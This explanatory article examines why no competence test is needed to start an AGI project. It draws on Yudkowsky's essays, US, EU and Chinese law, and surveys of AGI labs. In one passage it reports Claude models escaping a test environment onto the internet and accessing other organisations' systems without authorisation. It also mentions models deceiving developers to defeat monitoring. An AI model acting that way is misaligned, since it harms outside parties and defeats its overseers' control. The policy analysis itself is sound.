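# Unregulated entry into AGI development and proposals for a test of competence

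## What it means to start an AGI project without passing a test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, or better. Several companies are trying to build it, and some researchers fear that a badly built AGI could escape human control. In most countries, anyone with money, staff and computer chips may start such a project without first showing an authority that they are competent to run it. An entry test would require an organisation to pass a check before it began, separate from any rules on its later conduct. Some people want such a test, some want no test, and some want nobody to build AGI at all.

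Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog essay *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008) is an early account of the lack of an entry test. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. At one of the first AGI conferences, he had lunch with a man who ran a funded AGI project inside a major corporation. The man had better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, more experience and a great deal of computing power. Like nearly everyone in the field, he was writing code straight away instead of waiting for a theory precise enough to keep a self-improving system stable. Yudkowsky mentioned evolutionary psychology and learned that the man was a creationist. He wrote that he realized only then that "there was no test you needed to pass" to start an AGI project.

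This is not quite literally true, because a corporation had hired the man and somebody there had presumably approved his budget. But an employer checks whether a project might be worth the money, and has much less reason to ask what would happen to everyone else if it succeeded.

Yudkowsky attributed the man's presence in the field to self-selection. In his account, first-rate researchers such as John McCarthy tried to build human-level AI in the early days because nobody yet knew how hard it was, and McCarthy eventually realised that he couldn't do it. By 2008, researchers as able as Peter Norvig, Google's research director, knew their limits and worked in ordinary AI. That left AGI to people who mostly hadn't grasped the difficulty. Yudkowsky rated them as above-average scientists, better than the typical attendee at a mainstream AI conference but below the top names. He based this on his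 impressions from conferences, without the kind of count that later surveys of AGI projects attempted.

He worried about these people as a community, which he called a mob, rather than as individuals. Its members could learn from each other's partial successes and accumulate tricks until they had an AI that none of them could precisely control. He compared this to natural selection, which produced human intelligence without any understanding, by accumulating lucky successes. Anyone who cites the essay in support of an entry test has to address this, because a test screens organisations one at a time. If the danger comes from pooled results, turning away one weak project removes very little of it, and a strong project that publishes its methods may add more to the pool than a dozen weak ones.

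The essay also did not propose a test. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the world needed laws to stop people like this man. They asked because he had told them it was too early to talk about regulation. By March 2023 he had changed his mind, and in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), a TIME article, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) he asked for a law against any further escalation of AGI capabilities, which would apply to everyone rather than only to people who failed a test.

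Part of the selection argument looks outdated. Yudkowsky himself allowed in 2008 that a breakthrough might bring people of Norvig's class back into the field, and he now describes AI researchers' salaries as enormous, so today's entrants probably don't lack talent. He still holds the part about optimism, and wrote in 2026 that founders and investors "have been selected to be blind to difficulties". The mechanism is plausible. Suppose a hundred able people each estimate how hard it is to build AGI safely. Even if their varying estimates are right on average, the people who go on to found companies will tend to be those with the lowest estimates. His evidence is weaker, and consists mainly of Elon Musk's stated plan to build a superintelligence that values truth and therefore keeps humans alive. Some founders also take the problem seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option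 of slowing or pausing development, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), though only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stop at the same time.

### Whether an odd belief shows incompetence

Readers of *Above-Average AI Scientists* argued in the comments about whether creationism implies incompetence. A commenter signing as Ben G, evidently the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, replied that understanding the mind is separate from beliefs about the origin of the world. Goertzel granted that creationists might have somewhat lower IQs on average, but thought the relationship too weak to judge someone by once you know more specific facts about them. Yudkowsky knew such facts about the man in question, who had credentials, long experience and a project of his own.

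Another commenter gave counterexamples. Thomas Bayes, Robert Aumann, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam all held religious views that seemed irrational to the commenter, and all made major contributions to technical philosophy or the theory of rationality. Kary Mullis won a Nobel Prize for developing the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, and denied that HIV causes AIDS. Mullis is the hardest case for Yudkowsky, because a biochemist's error about a virus is much closer to his own field than a logician's religion is to logic. The cases show that the inference can fail, but not how often, because nobody has compiled a matching list of cranks who achieved nothing.

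The best defence of the inference came from a commenter who pointed out that creationism is a false account of how intelligence came to exist, and that a person trying to make intelligence might need a true one. Yudkowsky pressed the point by asking whether a creationist could build a mind from scratch reliably, as an individual and not by luck. Goertzel strongly agreed that one could.

AI's development since then favours Goertzel, at least on the question of how to build it. Engineers do not construct today's systems from a theory of the mind. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* explains that they write a fairly small program, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system talks like a person. Nobody decides most of what those numbers do. James Miller, another of the 2008 commenters, expected AGI to come from small continuous improvements to services such as Google search,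 which was closer to what happened than Yudkowsky's picture of a few great minds with a precise theory. An examiner in 2008 who insisted on such a theory would have turned away almost everyone who went on to build modern AI. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that they deserved to be turned away, since they don't know how to control what they are making. But in that case the test should examine whether candidates can control an AGI, and their views on evolution are a poor proxy for that.

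A commenter called Phil thought the trait to worry about was overconfidence, and saw more of it in Yudkowsky than in most of his rivals. Phil proposed to rank people by

intelligence × precision ÷ self-estimated precision,

where precision is the share of a person's answers that turn out to be good ones. Somebody who is right half the time and claims to be right 90% of the time gets 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56% of the score that an accurate self-estimate would have earned. Other commenters spotted the flaw, which is that the formula pays people to underrate themselves: be right 90% of the time, claim 45%, and your score doubles. One of them, Nick, preferred to divide intelligence by 1 plus the gap between real and claimed precision, whichever way the gap runs. Both versions need a record of what the candidate predicted and what happened, and such a record would tell an examiner a good deal more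 than lunch would. Yudkowsky had no such record. He acknowledged the force of a warning from the economist Robin Hanson that finding famous people impressive might only mean judging by the same cues that made them famous, but he kept to his own judgement for want of a better standard.

None of this affects the observation that no test existed, which would have been true even if the man at lunch had accepted evolution.

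### Competence and seriousness

A test could assess both competence and seriousness. Competence means having the skills, staff, security and methods to build and handle a powerful AI system safely. Seriousness means recognising the risks and committing money, staff and authority to managing them.

Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, is a capable builder that has shown little seriousness. It develops its Grok models in some of the world's largest datacentres, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, counts it among nine leading AI companies. In July 2026, the institute's panel of seven experts gave it an F, with a score of 0.65 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI has published a safety framework,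 but no procedure connects a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment. Seriousness requires safety rules that govern such decisions as well as written commitments. The institute relied on public material and a survey that five companies returned but xAI did not, so xAI may have safety measures the panel couldn't see. Still, xAI has clearly shown only the building half of competence, and the panel doubted whether it can handle a powerful system safely.

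Yudkowsky's own employer is the clearest case of seriousness without competence. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues explained in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from machines that make themselves smarter. It planned to work out how to build a safe AGI, which Yudkowsky called Friendly AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), published within days of the essay about the creationist, he recalled having to admit, "I don't know how to do this yet." Much remained unsolved five years later. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the record of a meeting with a grant-making foundation, he gave the mission as "just go do it", and his next task was to describe a batch of open problems.

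Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, told Yudkowsky in the comments that making AGI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to build AGI first. Without a test, people decide for themselves whether to start, and those who hold back are disproportionately people who would have done well on seriousness.

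In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that good intentions are easy to have, and that careful researchers stand out by how well they understand that a single misstep could be fatal and by their ability to tell strong assurances from weak ones. Telling them apart is a skill, so being careful requires some competence as well as good intentions. An organisation without that skill can, in good faith, spend heavily on safety measures that do not work.

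A competence test also needs a pass mark. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the entire field would be shut down tomorrow if people held AGI to the engineering standards of a road bridge. The highest overall grade in the 2026 index was Anthropic's C+. A pass mark based on what the task demands might therefore fail every applicant and amount to a ban. If the pass mark were based on current best practice instead, the test would certify methods that expert graders consider mediocre. A bill that requires "competence" without specifying which standard it means leaves the main decision to whoever writes the exam.

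### Where a project could be checked

The sample lab is an invented company with 40 staff, $2 billion raised and no revenue. On its way to AGI, it reaches five points at which an authority could intervene.

1. Founding. The lab incorporates, raises money and hires. An examiner could look at the people, the plan and the budget, and at nothing else, because nothing else exists.

2. Buying compute. The lab buys or rents thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips that train large models. Yudkowsky wanted governments to track every GPU sold when he wrote *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. His proposal in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is stricter: the chips would sit in a limited number of datacentres and run only under international supervision.

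3. Training. The lab runs the program that adjusts the model's numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, written as a power of ten. If the lab has 10,000 chips and each sustains 10^15 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations lasts about 116 days. Many laws use training compute to define a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model near the limit of current ability. Yudkowsky's 2023 article included a ceiling on training compute that would fall over the years, because better algorithms get the same ability out of fewer operations.

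4. Internal use. Staff put the finished model to work, perhaps on designing its successor, before anyone outside has seen it. The Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks before broad internal use and not after it.

5. Release. The public gets access. A government can still act at this stage, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its launch. That works while the model runs on the company's own machines. It does not work for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, since nobody can call the copies back.

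Founding a lab, making its first large purchase of compute and starting its first large training run all count as entry. The training run is included because the lab has no powerful system to mishandle before then. Checks on later runs, internal use and release govern the conduct of labs that have already entered, so they do not keep anyone from entering. They may well be better rules than an entry test, since by then there is a model to examine.

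Which projects an entry check catches depends on when it takes place. A check at founding relies on what the founders say they intend, so a lab that wants to avoid the test can call itself a software company. A check on chip sales is harder to evade because chips are expensive and physical. But a firm that already owns a datacentre can start an AGI project without buying anything, and a newcomer can start from somebody else's open-weight model and skip the large training run. The man Yudkowsky met in 2008 worked inside an established corporation and already had his computing power. A check on new companies would have missed him, and a check on chip sales probably would have too. A check at the start of training might have caught him, if his program had been large enough to require one.

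## Finding out what the law requires before a project starts

As of December 2026, no AI law in the United States, the European Union, China, the United Kingdom, South Korea or Japan requires a private company to prove its competence before it starts building AGI. Some of these governments can block or withdraw a finished model. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require the largest developers to register by telling the authorities who they are, but the authorities will have no power to turn them away. Nobody issues a licence to train a model, meaning permission that an authority can refuse, attach conditions to or withdraw.

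Ordinary law still applies. The sample lab may need planning permission for a datacentre, which the local council can refuse. But the council will consider noise, water and the power supply, whatever the datacentre will be used for.

At the five points where an authority could step in, the position is this:

| Checkpoint | Who may refuse | Who examines competence |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | Nobody | Nobody |
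| Buying compute | Nobody for domestic purchases; US export officials may block shipments of advanced chips abroad | Nobody |
| Training | Nobody, though New York and Illinois will fine a large developer that trains without registering | Nobody |
| Internal use | Nobody | Nobody in advance; from 2028, auditors in Illinois check whether large developers follow their own safety rules |
| Release | China's internet regulator; elsewhere, authorities that act after the launch | Nobody directly; Chinese officials look at content controls, and the EU may test a model for large-scale risks |

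### California, New York and Illinois

California acted first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who starts training a general-purpose model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A company that intends to exceed this threshold is therefore covered from the first day of training, perhaps months before it does so.

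On that first day the company has nothing to file, but it must tell the employees who handle safety incidents about their whistleblower rights. It must not retaliate against them or make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a critical safety incident occurs, it has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if somebody's life is in immediate danger.

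The developer must publish the first document, a transparency report, when it deploys the model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party. The report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on its use. None of these covers how the developer keeps the model under control. A developer that uses its model only in-house does not have to publish the report, even if it is using the model to design a successor.

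Developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates, must also publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, security against theft of the model and the use of outside assessors. These developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

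The act leaves the quality of the framework to the company. A large developer has to describe its approach to each subject and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. A company that accurately described a poor approach and followed it would seem to comply. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that because companies hold much of the expertise, the state lets them design their own safeguards, makes them disclose evidence and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later policy. That is a reasonable response to uncertainty about AI, but it assumes that the company knows how to design safeguards, which an entry test would check.

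New York and Illinois copied most of this and added registration. Under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). Illinois's SB 315 has a nearly identical clause, and both acts take effect on January 1, 2027. Because these clauses cover developing a model, they are the closest thing in US law to a precondition for training.

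According to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the RAISE Act its current text, the form identifies only the company and its trading names, its offices, its main owners and three contacts for officials. It does not cover staff skills or safety methods. The company also pays a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator may require further information and adopt rules on additional reporting, so it could perhaps start asking about competence. It would still have no stated power to reject a complete form for poor answers.

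A company that trains without registering faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, which is little more than a minute's sales for a business at the $500 million annual revenue threshold. New York's attorney general may separately seek up to $1 million for a first failure to transmit a required document and $3 million for later ones. A missing disclosure statement might count as such a failure. The state has not said how it would seek these penalties, and a spokesperson declined to give details, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

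New York has started building a regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported the appointment of DIGIT's first full-time employee in September 2026, with more to follow. The state has also launched a $55 million research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. If New York ever wanted an entry examination, it would probably turn to DIGIT and the centre, but for now they will be reviewing documents from companies that are already operating.

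Illinois has the strictest checking requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first counts as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The law requires the auditor, but not the developer, to have demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models.

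Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit looks at whether the developer substantially complied with the act, including by following its own framework. It also assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. This is close to what an examiner would want to know when judging whether a developer is serious. After a bad audit, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days and sends the redacted report to the state. The attorney general could then sue over a breach of the framework, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, but nobody may order the company to stop training.

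New York's RAISE Act requires transparency reports and incident reports from smaller frontier developers as well as large ones, as The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. The California and Illinois laws do the same. Newcomers could miss this because news reports, including the one from The Paypers, often wrongly describe the RAISE Act as a law for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers are exempt from the framework, registration and audit requirements, and the main penalty clauses of all three acts name only large developers. A small company that trained a frontier model and skipped its transparency report would therefore break three laws without facing a fine under those clauses, although a California employee who suffered retaliation could still sue it.

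The California legislature made this choice to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in its findings that such companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed". The state's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the terms under review, including "large frontier developer". The department must consider how well people can tell, before they begin training, whether the act will cover them.

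A newcomer who builds on someone else's open-weight model may fall outside the acts. The acts count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 operations, along with the original training. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has personally used, or intends to use, that much compute. On the plainest reading, a lab that spends 10^24 operations improving a downloaded model would not meet that definition, however capable the resulting model is. No court has yet settled the question.

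Cities cannot fill these gaps. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. A developer would also gain little by moving to a state such as Nevada. California will probably enforce its act against any company that sells AI products there, according to Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, and New York's act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three acts as a de facto national standard. If that is right, the national standard allows a well-funded startup to begin without telling anyone.

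### What the federal government can do

The federal government came closer to a rule about planned training under President Biden. His 2023 Executive Order 14110 called for companies to report planned and current training runs, along with how they would protect the resulting models from theft. Its threshold of 10^26 operations is the same as California's (DLA Piper, 2025). Companies would not have needed permission to train, but officials would have had a chance to ask questions before training began. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

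The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the removal of Biden's AI policies and a December 2025 executive order among the president's achievements. The order targets what the White House calls an inconsistent and costly patchwork of state laws. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute, so the three state acts stand unless Congress or a court displaces them. A federal draft bill would build on the same framework, but it is not law.

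The fact sheet accompanied an executive order of June 2026, under which developers can voluntarily submit models to the federal government for review. The newsletter Superintelligence reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already signed agreements letting the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, evaluate their models before release. Officials can learn a good deal from these reviews about what a model can do, but the reviews come too late to keep an incompetent developer from starting, and a developer who expects to do badly can decline to take part.

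Federal power extends beyond voluntary review, as Anthropic discovered the same month, when the Commerce Department used export law to issue an order against two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export law controls the transfer of goods, software and technology to other countries and to foreign nationals. Because a model on the internet has users everywhere, controlling foreign access can amount to controlling the launch. The department did not need an AI statute or a prior finding that Anthropic was incompetent.

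This episode suggests that the United States can stop an AI company, but it is a poor model for an entry test. Export powers cover where technology goes and who receives it, so the department can do little about a company that trains a model at home and shows it to no foreigner. These powers also give officials wide discretion. Anthropic was already at odds with the administration. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reported that the White House had taken a regulatory approach to the company despite its commitment to deregulation, and that Anthropic had refused to remove protections from its technology under pressure. Whatever the department's reasons were in June, a published test with fixed criteria would leave less room for suspicion about them.

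The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is gentler. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks for four layers of control:

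- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

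On paper, the accord covers more aspects of competence and seriousness than the state acts do, and it applies during training. But each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and leaves the signatories to develop standards together.

The clause on hacking covers a kind of incident that the state acts mostly miss. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other events are also reportable, such as a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.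 A break-in without injuries or deception would probably not qualify.

The accord has no legal consequences for a company that has not signed it. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes it as legally unenforceable even against the companies that did sign. Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting and did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, or the head of the chipmaker AMD, Lisa Su. Their companies may train models as before, and so may the sample lab, which was not invited.

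Staying out of the accord might even be legally safer, because a company that publicly promises an independent audit and then skips it could face a claim that it deceived customers or investors. The pressure on non-signers is commercial and political. Large customers may come to expect the four layers, and the accord leaves open making them law later.

### The European Union, China and other countries

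The EU is the only one of the six jurisdictions where a startup without revenue may have to contact the government before it trains a model. Under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" (risk large enough to affect the whole EU market or society) once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California figure. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will.

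The second half of that deadline matters most for entry. Companies plan large training runs in advance because they have to reserve the chips. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission says that providers should estimate their training compute before a large run begins and notify the Commission if the estimate passes the threshold. A lab may therefore have to give notice before it has trained anything.

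The Commission cannot respond to the notice by forbidding the training run. The notice contains the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The provider may add arguments that the model nonetheless poses no systemic risk, and if the Commission rejects them, the provider keeps the duties that go with a systemic-risk model. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware against intruders. Every provider of a general-purpose model also has to keep technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

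Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and as a last resort restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Without the fixed amount, a newcomer with no revenue could not be fined.

These duties apply to providers, meaning anyone who puts a model on the EU market. A lab in Texas that never offers its model to Europeans has no duties to the Commission. The same is broadly true of a lab that uses its model only for internal work, as long as the work isn't essential to a product for others and doesn't affect people's rights. An AGI project that used its best model only to speed up its own research could therefore stay outside the act for a long time.

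China may have the strictest controls on public chatbots. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice the provider waits for the regulator's acceptance before launching, so this works as a release approval, meaning official permission to make a particular finished model available. Training a model requires no such filing, and the measures expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

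The Chinese assessment also differs from an entry test, because a developer could do very well on it without knowing how to control an AGI. In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee tells providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them, and get acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. The document's list of risks includes threats to state power, discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of personal rights.

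The rules are lighter elsewhere. The United Kingdom has no statute requiring permission to train or release a frontier model. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, and Microsoft signed such an agreement in 2026. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life and report the results to a ministry. The ministry has no power to forbid the training. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 calls for businesses to cooperate with government policy but contains no fines.

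### Following the sample lab through two training runs

Suppose the sample lab, with its 40 staff, $2 billion and no revenue, is in San Francisco and plans to sell its models in all three states and in the EU. It rents the 10,000 chips from the earlier example, which together sustain 10^19 operations a second.

The lab's first run will use 5×10^25 operations and take 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days, so a run that starts on February 1, 2027 ends on March 31. It is half the size that would trigger the three state acts, and the lab files nothing with any American authority before or during training. The lab must notify the European Commission, however, because the run will pass 10^25 operations. That happens after 11.6 days, on February 12, but the lab knows it will happen once it settles the size of the run. If it does so on January 11, the notice is due by January 25, a week before training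 starts.

The second run will use 2×10^26 operations and takes 231 days, from May 1 to about December 18, 2027. The lab becomes a frontier developer in California on May 1, although the total doesn't pass 10^26 until August 25. It still doesn't count as a large one, because investment is not revenue. The lab releases this model in January 2028. Its paperwork for the two runs looks like this:

| When | Run of 5×10^25 | Run of 2×10^26 |
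|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks of settling the size of the run | Notice to the European Commission | Another notice to the European Commission |
| First day of training | Nothing | No filing; safety staff receive notice of their whistleblower rights |
| After a serious incident | Report to the European Commission | The same, plus reports to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days if the incident meets their definitions |
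| At release in the United States | Description of the training data on the lab's website | The same, plus a transparency report with the seven basic items |
| At release in the EU | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of the training data, evidence of risk assessment and testing; an authorised representative in the EU | The same |

A separate California law on generative AI requires the description of the training data. The California Legislature's digest of SB 53 mentions this law, which has no compute threshold.

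Before either run, the lab sends only one notice, to the European Commission, and it mainly concerns the amount of compute. If the lab gave up European customers, it could spend the whole $2 billion without sending any notice.

Commercial success would change the lab's obligations only after a delay, because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year. If the new model brings in $600 million during 2028, the lab counts as large from January 1, 2029. It then has to register with New York and Illinois, publish a safety framework and start sending summaries of its internal risk assessments. Illinois's audit requirement applies to it from April 1, 2029, more than a year after the model's release and nearly two years after training began.

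Ownership affects a project's legal duties more than success does. If a corporation with $10 billion in revenue controlled the same 40 people, they would count as a large developer from the first day of the second run. They would need a published framework in California and New York, and a disclosure statement in New York or Illinois if they trained or operated the model there. The corporate project that Yudkowsky came across in 2008 would be in that position today if it trained at this scale. Its owner would have to register the company's name, addresses and three contacts, but not the qualifications of the man running the project.

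## Finding out who is entering and how well prepared they are

No government keeps a list of AGI projects, and the filing rules in New York, Illinois and the EU will reveal only some of them. Researchers rely on websites, papers and press reports to find the rest. The most thorough counts come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank.

### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

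*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first count and found 45 active projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries.

The second survey started from the 2017 list. The researchers read three years of the field's journal and conference proceedings, took suggestions from readers and searched the web, mostly in English. They added two sites that the first survey had not used: Crunchbase, a database of startups, and GitHub, where programmers share code.

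The list included projects that described their work as AGI, or that did research towards something people would regard as AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. Each project also had to have been active between 2018 and 2020. A blog post was enough evidence of activity, because the real work might be private. Projects that used only deep learning, the training of large neural networks that later produced today's chatbots, had to state explicitly that they aimed to build AGI, because otherwise they would have far outnumbered all the others.

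The survey recorded seven attributes of each project, some of which could have more than one value:

| Attribute | Result for the 72 projects |
|---|---|
| Type of institution | 39 at least partly in private companies, 15 in universities, 6 in listed companies, 6 in nonprofits, 3 in government, 7 with no institution |
| Open-source code | 33 publish some code, 5 share it on request, 34 have none that the researchers could find |
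| Military connections | 9 have some, 2 have none, 61 unclear |
| Lead country | 32 in the United States, 5 in China, 4 in the United Kingdom, the rest scattered |
| Stated goal | 38 want to benefit humanity, 26 want knowledge, 3 want profit, 18 give no clear goal |
| Engagement with safety | 18 active, 12 acknowledge the issue, 4 dismiss it, 38 unclear |
| Size | 30 small (about 5 full-time staff or fewer), 38 in between, 4 large (about 50 or more) |

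Nearly all of the rise from 45 to 72 projects comes from better searching, which matters if the figures are quoted in support of a bill. When Fitzgerald and colleagues went back over 2017 with the new methods, they found at least 70 projects from that year, more than a third of which the first survey had missed. Of the 39 projects that appeared only in the second survey, 37 were in the two smallest size classes.

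A quarter of the 72 projects were active on safety, meaning that they made some dedicated effort to address it. The survey did not judge the quality of that effort, and a project that worked on safety while calling the usual worries misguided still counted as active. Some of the 38 projects classed as unclear may have been doing safety work in private. Companies did only slightly better than universities, with 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects at least acknowledging the issue, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones. These results are evidence of how seriously projects took safety, and mostly of how seriously they said they took it, but the survey did not try to measure competence.

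A further 39 groups claimed a focus on AGI but showed little or no sign of working on it. Their work included a checkers program, several chatbots and a Python library for handling dates and times. Fitzgerald and colleagues suspected that some had borrowed the term to attract attention, and left all 39 out of the total. An official who relied on organisations' descriptions of themselves to decide whom to test would also have to judge which claims to accept, under legal scrutiny.

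The survey's omissions turned out to matter more. Asking who claimed to be building AGI was a poor way to find out who would get close. The researchers searched seven large technology companies, including Alibaba and Amazon, and found no AGI project at any of them. They classed Google Brain, then one of Google's AI groups, as mainly concerned with narrow AI, meaning AI for particular tasks. People at Google Brain had already co-written the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute now grades as leading developers, only OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta (then Facebook) had projects on the 2020 list. Several of the others did not exist yet, so no survey could have included them.

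Secret projects are another gap in the count. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence until later, so the researchers guessed that about six more were working unseen in 2020. They found no military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but noted that such a programme might well be classified. They also could not count people who quietly worked with code that others had published.

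### The new labs

Venture capitalists now keep lists of entrants so they can invest in them. They call these companies neolabs, meaning startups in which well-known researchers pursue a long-term technical breakthrough, often with nothing to sell. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 such labs founded in two years, with $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, an essay by the investment firm Radical Ventures, gives figures of more than 40 labs and $40 billion over three years.

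Neither figure is a count of AGI projects. Radical Ventures attributes only $15 billion of funding to new labs that pursue general intelligence, and that total goes out of date quickly. The six labs profiled in *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch, have alone raised about $18 billion, including a round that closed in December 2026. Press coverage is unreliable even for sums this large. FutureSearch puts the funding of Safe Superintelligence, one of the six, at more than double the figure most coverage gives.

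These four labs show the range:

| Lab | Founded | Raised | Staff | Raised per employee | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | June 2024 | About $8 billion | About 50 | $160 million | A safe superintelligence, and no other product |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | About $4.6 billion | About 230 | $20 million | Open-weight frontier models |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | $1.2 billion | 43 | $28 million | AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering |
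| Flapping Airplanes | Late 2025 | At least $1 billion | A couple of dozen | About $40 million | Training AI with less data and computing power |

The sample lab, with $50 million per employee, would not be unusual in this group. By headcount alone, Flapping Airplanes would have fallen in the middle size class of the 2020 survey. Size was a rough proxy for capability when small projects were mostly hobbies, but it is a much worse one now.

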